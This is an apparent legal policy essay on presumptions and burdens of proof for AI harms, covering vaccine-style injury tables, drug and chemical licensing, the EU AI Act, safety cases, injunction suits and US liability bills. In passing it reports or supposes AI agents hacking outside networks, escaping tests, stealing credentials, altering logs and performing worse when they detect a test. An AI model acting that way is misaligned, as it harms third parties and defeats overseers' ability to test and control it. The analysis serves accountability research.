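An entry modeled on the Vaccine Injury Table would name a type of system, a type of harm and a period of time. For example, a court might presume that an AI agent caused an intrusion if its developer ran it with internet access and without independent monitoring, the agent connected to the victim's network, and the intrusion began within 72 hours of the connection. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that an identified person or another system was responsible.

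Harm from chatbots is better suited to a list, because many injuries have already been alleged. But an entry should not presume causation from timing alone, because so many people use chatbots that some will harm themselves soon after a conversation that did not contribute to it. The entry should require a transcript in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, and perhaps evidence that the user had repeatedly returned to the subject.

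A list is least helpful when the victim doesn't know which system harmed her. A vaccine petitioner has a medical record that identifies the vaccine, and the government can obtain a miner's employment history. Where exposure records are missing, the PACT Act presumes exposure from where a veteran served. It would be much less reasonable to presume that a developer's agents reached a victim merely because they were running at the time, since many companies run agents on any given day.

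### Who would keep it up to date

HHS took about five years to add shoulder injuries to the Table. It based the change mainly on a 2012 scientific report, along with the work of nine internal groups and an advisory commission (Federal Register, 2017). An AI list would need faster updates. Its entries should describe capabilities and controls rather than particular models, as should the findings of a permanent C8-style panel.

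A legislature could ask such a panel to recommend changes to the list, and require a regulator to accept them or explain its refusal within a few months. The PACT Act created a similar procedure, with public notice and regular scientific review, and in January 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs added several blood and urinary cancers to its list.

Whoever controls the list will also face political pressure. The Congressional Research Service attributes the attempt to remove shoulder injuries partly to a change in administration, and mentions press speculation that the current health secretary may try to add autism. People can challenge such changes in court. A legislature could require the regulator to publish the evidence for every addition and removal, and let entries expire unless the panel renews them. But victims of an older system that companies still use could then lose the presumption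 because nobody had updated the entry.

### The first catastrophe

Scientists can usually put an injury on a list only after it has happened many times. Suppose, for illustration, that developers run 1,000 dangerous tests a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator should then expect a catastrophe about once a decade, but the chance of getting through five years without one is about 61 percent. If the regulator listed only harms that had already occurred, its list would probably still be empty after those five years. The difficulty would be even greater for rarer events.

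Injury claims can be hard to win when a product is new, as with COVID-19 vaccines. People who say these vaccines injured them must use a separate federal program, which requires compelling scientific evidence for any injury not on one of its lists. By June 2026 it had found 149 people eligible in 8,004 decisions, or about 2 percent, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claims were denied because medical records were missing, so the high standard of proof does not explain the whole difference from the ordinary vaccine program.

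Funding would be another problem. Vaccine injuries are spread over many years, and the average payment to petitioners was about $138,000 in fiscal year 2025. A single AI incident that did $6 billion of damage would cost more than the vaccine program has paid since it began in 1988. A small tax on AI use might cover frequent, modest injuries, but anything larger would require insurance or a government guarantee.

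These laws could also list events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as agents escaping from tests, stealing credentials or altering logs. The victim of a new kind of disaster could then use the list to establish that a system was capable of one of these steps. She would still have to connect that step to her loss, and something like the *Althen* test would suit this. Judge Mayer accepted Althen's claim even though her injury involved "a sequence hitherto unproven in medicine", because she had a credible theory, a logical sequence of events and the right timing. If the developer has kept the agents' transcripts, they may show the sequence of events that led to the victim's loss.

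## Making developers prove safety before harm occurs

A presumption in a damages suit helps only if the victim survives, the courts still function and the developer can pay. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than its assets. Even if it were certain to lose in court, a company that cared only about its own losses would spend no more than $1 billion to prevent the disaster. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American law caps what the nuclear industry pays after an accident without limiting the harm the accident can cause.

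For some dangerous products, legislatures have therefore put the burden of proof on the producer before anyone is hurt. These laws differ in what the producer must show and in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

### Drug licensing

In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. It killed more than 100 people. No law required safety tests, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to seize the product for false labeling, because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

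Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. A company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180, so the system was closer to notification than to licensing.

Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that default. An American company applied to sell the sedative in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. But the company had given more than two million tablets to American doctors for supposed research, which the law barely regulated, and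 at least 17 children in the United States were born with defects.

The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. They also required applicants to show, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, that the drug works. An applicant must submit full reports of its studies, including unfavorable ones, along with the drug's ingredients, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA can refuse approval because the tests were inadequate, without showing that the drug is dangerous.

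Congress also tightened control of the research stage. Before first giving a new drug to people, a company must now send the FDA its plan and existing safety data, then wait 30 days. An AI licensing law that applied only from release would repeat the mistake Congress made in 1938, because it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in testing.

Delays in approving drugs also harm patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made reviews much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues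 estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in that period and later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. So a good part of the harm from licensing came from understaffing, which a legislature can fix without moving the burden of proof back to the public.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, applies a similar idea to tens of thousands of substances. Before 2007, companies could go on selling most existing chemicals unless the authorities found a problem, and the authorities had little data to help them find one. Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year without registering it. To register, a company must supply data on the substance's properties and uses. The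 requirements grow with the quantity, and from 10 tonnes a year the company must also assess the substance's safety.

The EU's chemicals agency registers chemicals without approving them. It first checks only whether the file is complete, and the company can generally go ahead after three weeks if the agency raises no objection. The agency originally had to examine the quality of at least 5 percent of files, but so many lacked required data that the Commission raised the minimum to 20 percent in 2020. A similar rule for AI would produce many documents that someone would have to review.

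REACH is much stricter about the substances it lists as most dangerous, such as some that cause cancer. A company that wants to keep using one must show that it controls the risk adequately. If it cannot, it must show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

### The AI Act's computing threshold

The closest equivalent to these laws for frontier AI is a rebuttable presumption in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 51, as Kierans and colleagues quote it, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to reach that number, but 10,000 such chips would take 29 days. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate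 a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The number of operations is a practical trigger because the developer knows it early, often before training starts, though it is a weak indicator of danger. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, the classification stands, so the developer bears something close to a burden of persuasion.

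Few developers have much reason to rebut the presumption. A company that advertises its model as one of the best in the world would have to tell the regulator that the model is unremarkable. The strongest candidates for a rebuttal are older or inefficient models that used a lot of computing power for modest results, and there are more of these every year. The research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. Outsiders may not learn how the Commission treats such arguments, because the act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has rejected.

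The presumption only determines which developers must test their models for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It does not presume that a model is unsafe. Developers can release a model without waiting for approval, though the Commission can later restrict or recall it. It is unclear whether any of this covers internal testing. The EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about agents that hacked outside organizations, but legal experts dispute whether the act applies, according to a summary of Euronews' reporting by Bot Mutiny, the site that published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

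### The Senate's draft

In September 2026, US Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would have gone further. They were considering a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test its products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The government could also have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged the decision in federal court.

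The senators never published a text, and the reports don't specify who would have had to persuade whom. A developer that had to answer the secretary's demand would carry a burden of production. If the government then had to convince a judge that the model was unsafe, the public would still lose whenever the evidence was unclear. The developer would lose in those cases if the secretary could block a release for inadequate proof and a judge reviewed only whether her decision was reasonable. A drafter could assign the burden of persuasion in one sentence, and that choice probably matters more than the definition of "reasonable", which Rozen could not establish either.

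The draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, which was a drawback for people who prefer state law. It also faced a likely veto. President Trump said on September 14 that existing powers were adequate.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won control of Congress. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that on November 20 Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly once the new Congress meets, and that one senator proposed a special committee. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes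 two other drafts they could start from, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat's framework for catastrophic risks and a House bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

| Rule | What the producer must show | What happens if the authority does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US drug law, 1938 to 1962 | Evidence of safety | The company can sell the drug after 60 days |
| US drug law since 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | The drug stays off the market |
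| EU chemicals registration | Data on the substance and its uses | The company can generally go ahead after three weeks |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | That the model does not pose systemic risks, if the developer wants to avoid the extra duties | The developer can release the model, but the extra duties apply |
| US Senate draft, September 2026 | Reasonable precautions, if the commerce secretary asks | The developer can apparently release the model |

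### What a developer would submit

Several industries already meet such a burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and an operator cannot run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. Nuclear operators write them too. Kierans and colleagues think that better catalogs of AI risks have made it easier to adapt the method to AI.

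The writer starts with one claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. For a test of hacking agents, the main claim might be that the agents will not damage anyone else's computers. It could rest on three others: the agents have no route to the internet, a monitor would detect within minutes an attempt to find one, and staff would then stop the test. An engineer's inspection could support the first, and a drill with a deliberately misbehaving agent could support the second. The third needs a written rule about who must stop the test and when. A reviewer can challenge any of these claims, but would find it much harder to challenge a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

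In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisors judge it safe. The inability argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it fails as models improve. After the Hugging Face attack, a developer can hardly argue that frontier agents are unable to break into a company's network. That leaves control as the most promising argument for now, because outsiders can inspect a network connection more reliably than a model's intentions.

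Tests alone cannot show that a failure is extremely rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 tasks, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests without failing is about 5 percent (0.999 to the power of 3,000). After 3,000 clean tests, a developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in a million, the developer needs about 3 million. A model that passed all 3 million tests could still fail ten times a day if it carried out 10 million tasks a day. Drug trials have the same limit, which is why some side effects are discovered only after millions of people have taken a drug.

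Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell test transcripts from real ones, so a model might behave well because it has recognized a test. In capability tests, success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it, but failure may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time.

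A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called that document "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed the danger that destroyed it. Kierans and colleagues cite a similar finding about Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid the "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient facts. The usual remedy is to hire an independent reviewer to look for flaws in the argument. The senators were divided on this point, and Stan reports that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests.

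### Asking a judge to stop an activity

Without a licensing law, people who fear a catastrophe have to ask a court for an injunction and bear the burden of proof. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general also used four days later alongside his nuisance claim.

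The nonprofits first need the right to sue. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and a catastrophe that has not happened cannot have caused such a loss. According to Swenson, the groups say that they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat. This is probably enough at the start of the case, because the Supreme Court of California held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that such spending can count if it serves the group's mission and is not merely preparation for a lawsuit. In federal court they might have failed, as did two men who sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The Ninth Circuit ruled that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle them to sue.

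The plaintiffs must then show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: AI systems that improve themselves, the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The claim about hacking looks strongest, since California already prohibits unauthorized access to computers and the plaintiffs can point to incidents. No statute prohibits building superintelligence. The plaintiffs also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance, but judges have traditionally hesitated to stop a nuisance before it happens unless it is highly probable.

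The hardest question is how probable the harm must be. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. California's judges can instead weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Suppose a one-year halt would cost $200 billion and a catastrophe $10 trillion. The halt would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points, but a judge who required the catastrophe to be likely would refuse it even if it cut the probability from 40 percent to zero.

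Justice Howard Ryan of the Illinois Supreme Court addressed this mismatch in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). The court ordered a company to close a hazardous waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste, before anyone had shown that any of it had leaked. In a separate opinion, Ryan argued that the more severe the potential harm, the lower the probability a court should require. That seems the right rule for catastrophic risk. But engineers could examine the waste site's physical features, whereas the nonprofits rely heavily on what executives have said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. His estimate concerns AI in general and does not show how much the risk would fall if five American companies stopped while others continued.

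Money could also be an obstacle for the nonprofits. A California judge who grants a private plaintiff a preliminary injunction must normally require a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. No nonprofit could afford the bond for a halt at five of the world's leading AI companies. The state doesn't have to post one. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the Supreme Court of California also held that when a government seeks to stop a violation of an ordinance that authorizes injunctions, and will probably win, judges should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. The attorney general could argue for the same presumption, but the nonprofits probably could not.

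A request for an injunction may have an effect before a judge rules on it. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, writes that the motion is pending and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the filing, saying it would not resume until it had more safeguards. The company may have had other reasons to pause. Florida's request is easier to grant than the nonprofits' because it sets a condition that OpenAI can meet. A judge who will not halt development across the industry might still order one company to keep its hacking agents off the internet unless an independent monitor is watching.

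### The case against, and the replies

None of the laws above demands proof that harm is impossible. The FDA, for example, approves drugs with fatal side effects if the benefits are large enough. Critics of requiring proof of safety in advance often object that nobody can prove a negative, but that is mostly wrong as an objection to these laws. It has some force for catastrophic risk, because tests cannot show that the probability of catastrophe is low enough to tolerate. No developer could currently supply strong evidence that a highly capable model would never try to escape control, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Some supporters would welcome that. Legislators who don't want a ban could instead require proof of things that developers can show, such as working containment and a tested shutdown procedure.

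Another objection is that a heavy burden protects large companies from competition. Safety evidence costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one, and large companies can afford more lawyers. Kierans and colleagues reply that strict documentation rules in aviation "have not stifled aviation innovation" and have helped it by reducing uncertainty about liability. Aviation is an awkward example, though, since Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large passenger jets. Thresholds are a better answer. A $20 million safety case would add 2 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but it would ruin a startup that spent $5 million. REACH requires less of companies that handle small quantities, and the FDA can waive a small company's first application fee. A threshold based on computing power similarly reduces the burden on small AI developers, as long as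 cheap models remain less dangerous than expensive ones.

The strongest objection to requiring proof of safety first is that it can delay or block beneficial products. Regulators can expect public blame for approving a dangerous product, but people rarely know which deaths an earlier drug approval would have prevented, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. Speed also matters more for AI than for drugs, because a frontier model may be obsolete by the end of a ten-month review. A delay in one country could also let foreign developers catch up, although Thune believes that Congress can address the gravest threats without hurting America's position.

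Legislators can limit these losses by regulating dangerous activities rather than every new model. A developer could get approval once for a containment system and then use it to test several generations of models. It would need a new review only if it changed the system or a model showed a new ability to defeat it. For less dangerous work, such as testing agents on computers with no outside connection, the 1938 default would be enough, so the developer would file its safety case and could start after a short wait unless the regulator objected. Giving the same agents internet access would require explicit approval, so a regulator's failure to respond would hold up the developer only where a mistake could hurt people outside the company.

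## Choosing the facts that trigger a presumption

A legislature that wants courts to presume a developer's fault has to decide which fact the claimant must prove first. Ideally, outsiders can verify that fact, it is much more common among careless developers than careful ones, and a developer can avoid it only by becoming safer. It is also more useful if a regulator can act on it before anyone is harmed. No single fact meets all of these conditions.

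### How often a trigger is right

Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 harmful incidents, and the developer was at fault in 100 of them. One state presumes fault whenever the developer's logs of an incident are incomplete. They are incomplete in 80 of the 100 incidents involving fault and 90 of the other 900, so the presumption applies 170 times and is right 80 times, or 47 percent. Another state presumes fault only if staff received an alert and let the agents continue. That happened in 50 of the 100 incidents involving fault and 18 of the other 900, so this presumption is right 74 percent of the time when it applies, but it misses half of the incidents involving fault.

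Incomplete logs are eight times as common in incidents where the developer was at fault as in incidents where it was not, so they have a likelihood ratio of 8. Ignored alerts have a ratio of 25. Because incidents without fault outnumber those with fault by nine to one, a presumption of fault will be right more often than wrong only if the fact that triggers it has a ratio above 9.

| Trigger | Incidents involving fault that it catches | Blameless incidents that it catches | How often it is right |
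| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete logs | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% |
| Ignored alert | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 74% |
| Either | 90 of 100 | 106.2 of 900 | 46% |
| Both | 40 of 100 | 1.8 of 900 | 96% |

The last two rows assume that incomplete logs and ignored alerts occur independently within each group. They probably overlap more than that, so requiring both would be less than 96 percent accurate. It would also leave at least half of the faults outside the presumption.

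Developers will change their behavior once the law takes effect. If careless ones learn to keep complete but uninformative logs, incomplete logs might appear in only 20 percent of incidents involving fault. If one incident in ten involved fault, and the rate of incomplete logs among the others stayed at 10 percent, the presumption would be right in 20 of every 110 incidents that triggered it, or 18 percent. A legislature should therefore recheck a trigger's accuracy after a few years.

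### Large harms and dangerous capabilities

Outsiders can easily verify deaths and destroyed property, and a developer can do little to hide a regional blackout. But the size of a disaster depends heavily on luck. If agents escape from a test and wipe the first computer they reach, it might hold holiday photographs or a hospital's patient records, and the developer's precautions would be the same either way. The scale of harm is therefore a poor reason to presume fault. It works better as a way to limit a harsh rule to the disasters lawmakers had in mind.

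Lawmakers could instead use the scale of a threatened harm, which would let the government act earlier. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, with a threshold of 50 people. SB 53 uses a similar number in its definition of catastrophic risk. But estimating a risk is much harder than counting deaths, and the best evidence that a risk is imminent will often be in the developer's logs.

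A dangerous-capability test can show, before any harm occurs, that a model is able to break into networks or guide someone through making a pathogen. That is good evidence of general causation, so a court could reasonably presume that the model was able to cause such harm. But it is weak evidence of fault, because a careful company's model may be just as capable as a careless company's.

Developers can also avoid this trigger by testing badly or not at all. Independent testing would help. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require the Department of Energy to set up a program to test advanced AI. Even then, a model might perform below its ability when it detects a test.

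### Broken rules and broken promises

Breach of a safety rule is much better evidence of fault, provided the rule exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The European Union's product rules already presume a defect from such a breach. American maritime law has used a breach to shift the burden on causation since *The Pennsylvania* (1873), in which a steamship hit a sailing ship, the Mary Troop, in thick fog. The law required the Mary Troop, which was under way, to sound a foghorn, but its crew was ringing a bell, the signal for ships at anchor. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Mary Troop's side had to prove that this mistake "could not have been" a cause of the collision. The Mary Troop's side failed to prove this, and because the steamship had also been going too fast, the two sides had to share the loss.

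An AI law could adopt a milder version. If a statute required an independent monitor for hacking agents and a developer ran them without one, the developer would have to prove after an attack that a monitor probably would not have prevented it. A regulator could also cite the breach to stop a test before any attack. The main weakness is that the United States has few detailed safety rules for frontier AI, and outsiders may not learn that a developer has broken one internally.

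Developers' own safety frameworks could fill some of the gap. If a company has written that it will stop a test after certain alerts, it has judged that precaution worth taking, so skipping it is good evidence of carelessness. But presuming fault from a broken promise gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to stop a test within 10 minutes of an alert and takes 15, while another promises to "respond appropriately" and takes two days. Only the first has clearly broken its promise, even though it responded much faster. This is one reason American courts usually let jurors consider a company's internal rules without treating every departure as negligence.

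A legislature could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must contain, including time limits, but it would also need someone to check compliance. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to third-party audits. An auditor's finding that a company had departed from its plan would make a good trigger, because a claimant could prove it without seeing the company's messages.

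Anyone with the right to request mandatory records can also easily verify that they are missing, and inspectors can look for gaps before an incident. Missing records distinguish careless developers from careful ones only moderately well, since an agent can alter the logs of a company that took reasonable precautions.

### Earlier incidents

Under traditional common law, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite if he already knew the dog was dangerous. An earlier bite is the usual proof, but a habit of lunging at strangers may be enough. A similar rule for AI could presume that a developer was at fault for an agent's escape if the developer's agents had already escaped from a test in much the same way, even if the earlier escape did no damage.

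Developers usually excuse a new kind of failure by saying that nobody expected it, which is much less convincing the second time. But the number of incidents alone is poor evidence of carelessness, because it also depends on how many tests a developer runs. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, a developer that runs 100 tests has about a 10 percent chance of at least one, while an equally careful developer that runs 1,000 tests has a 63 percent chance. A fairer trigger would be whether the developer ran similar tests again without fixing the cause of the earlier escape.

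Lawmakers would also have to define "similar". American courts already face this question in product liability cases, where they generally admit evidence of earlier accidents only if those accidents were substantially similar to the one at issue. For AI agents, similarity should depend on which safeguards failed. If one agent reached a university through an open network connection and another later reached a bank through the same connection, the two incidents should count as similar, even though the victims have little in common.

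This trigger depends on companies reporting incidents that could later count against them. On October 9, 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A statute could encourage companies to report incidents honestly by making concealment itself a trigger. A reported incident would count against the developer only if the developer failed to fix the problem within a set time.

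### Hidden processes and section 295

Since 1988, American patent law has had a rule for cases where the patent owner can't get the evidence she needs. The owner of a patent on a way of making a chemical can buy a rival's chemical and analyze it, but the analysis may not reveal how the rival made it. The rival's factory may also be abroad, where an American court can't easily compel anyone to answer questions. Under section 295 of the Patent Act, the owner has to show a "substantial likelihood" that the rival used her process, and that she made a "reasonable effort" to find out which process it actually used but couldn't. The court then presumes that the rival used hers, and the rival bears the burden of persuasion that it didn't.

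According to congressional committee reports, a substantial likelihood is less than a preponderance of the evidence but more than a slight possibility. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property lets members adopt a very similar rule, and requires them to take account of the responding manufacturer's interest in protecting its secrets.

A claimant's failed efforts to obtain proof are a good reason to shift the burden only when the claimant also has some evidence against the defendant. The failed efforts alone are not evidence of fault, because an innocent company's records may be just as hard to get. Section 295 requires both failed efforts and some evidence, as does the European Union's presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

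Such a low threshold can still give accurate results if innocent defendants can easily clear themselves. Suppose 100 patent owners each sue a rival and show a 35 percent likelihood of infringement, so 35 of the rivals used the patented process and 65 did not. If 90 percent of the innocent rivals can prove which process they used, only 6.5 of them lose. If 5 percent of the infringers mislead the court, the other 33 or so lose, so the court is right about 84 percent of the companies it holds liable. If only half of the innocent rivals could prove their process, that figure would fall to 51 percent.

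Section 295 is therefore a good model for presumptions about facts that a developer can look up. It could help a claimant prove whose agents attacked her, whether the developer had switched off its safeguards, or whether staff had run a required test. For example, an intruder might have used a password that existed only on one developer's test system. If the victim asked that developer for its network logs and received nothing useful, a court could presume that the developer's agents were responsible. The rule would work less well for proving why a model did something, because an innocent developer may not know either.

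A statute should also define "reasonable effort". Otherwise, a claimant might have to fight over documents for two years, as The New York Times did, before the burden shifted. One option is to require a written request that names the incident and the records, and to give the developer 60 days to answer under a confidentiality agreement. Silence or an unusable answer would count as a failed effort. Claimants should be able to make this request before suing, since they may not yet know whom to sue.

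| Trigger | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it separate fault from bad luck? | How could someone game it? | Does it operate before harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | Easily | Poorly | By disputing which losses count | No |
| Breach of a safety rule | Sometimes, with inspections | Well, if the rule targets that harm | By following the letter of a vague rule | Yes |
| Departure from the developer's own framework | With audits | Fairly well | By promising less | Yes |
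| Missing mandatory records | Yes, on request | Moderately | By keeping uninformative records | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability test result | If someone independent runs the test | Poorly, but it helps to prove general causation | By testing badly | Yes |
| Earlier similar incident | If developers report incidents | Well, if the developer had not fixed the cause | By hiding incidents | Before the next harm |
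| Failed reasonable efforts to obtain proof | Yes | Not on its own | By making token requests or burying the answer | Rarely |

### The bills in Congress

Liability has support from politicians who otherwise disagree about regulating AI. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. The legal experts she cites doubt that existing laws are strong enough.

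The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, shows why. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue, but that lawmakers wrote the statute's intent requirements for human hackers. Even its provision on recklessly causing damage requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally. A claimant could argue that a company was reckless if it gave a highly capable hacking model some internet access and disabled its safeguards. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system caused the intrusion. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody legally responsible.

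Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, to close this gap. According to the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would amend the hacking statute and create criminal and civil liability. An agent's operator would be liable for knowingly letting it cause hacking damage recklessly. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan differently, as liability for "reckless design".

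That difference affects what a claimant has to prove. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so she would need evidence of what the staff were thinking. Under the "should have known" version, published test results might be enough to prove that the developer should have known about the agent's abilities. But she would still have to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable, and the developer holds most of the evidence on that.

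As 葉 describes the bill, it changes what the claimant has to prove without shifting the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. An amendment could shift the burden of persuasion, so that once the claimant proved that a developer's agent had broken into her computer, the developer would have to persuade the jury that its safeguards were reasonable. This could apply only in civil cases, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a criminal court may not shift to the defendant the burden of disproving an element of the crime.

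Representative Lori Trahan's discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released on October 7 according to Targeted News Service, goes further on fault. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Claimants would therefore not have to prove negligence, and developers could not avoid liability by disproving it.

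Neither Wu nor Stanciuc mentions a presumption of causation, so the claimant would apparently still have to prove whose agent harmed her and that it caused her loss.

Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm recommended a narrower version of strict liability at a Senate hearing on September 30. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would apply it to serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks, and let people sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute for other losses.

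An older bill by Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act (US Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. The claimant would have to prove a lack of reasonable care by a preponderance of the evidence. But the bill would allow an inference that a design defect caused the harm, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This would give the claimant some help in proving causation, although she would still bear the burden of persuasion.

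### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures that uses scale of harm as its trigger. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, and make developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm". A harm qualifies if it includes any of the following:

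- at least 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or from all of one developer's models over 12 months. Property damage also counts over 12 months.

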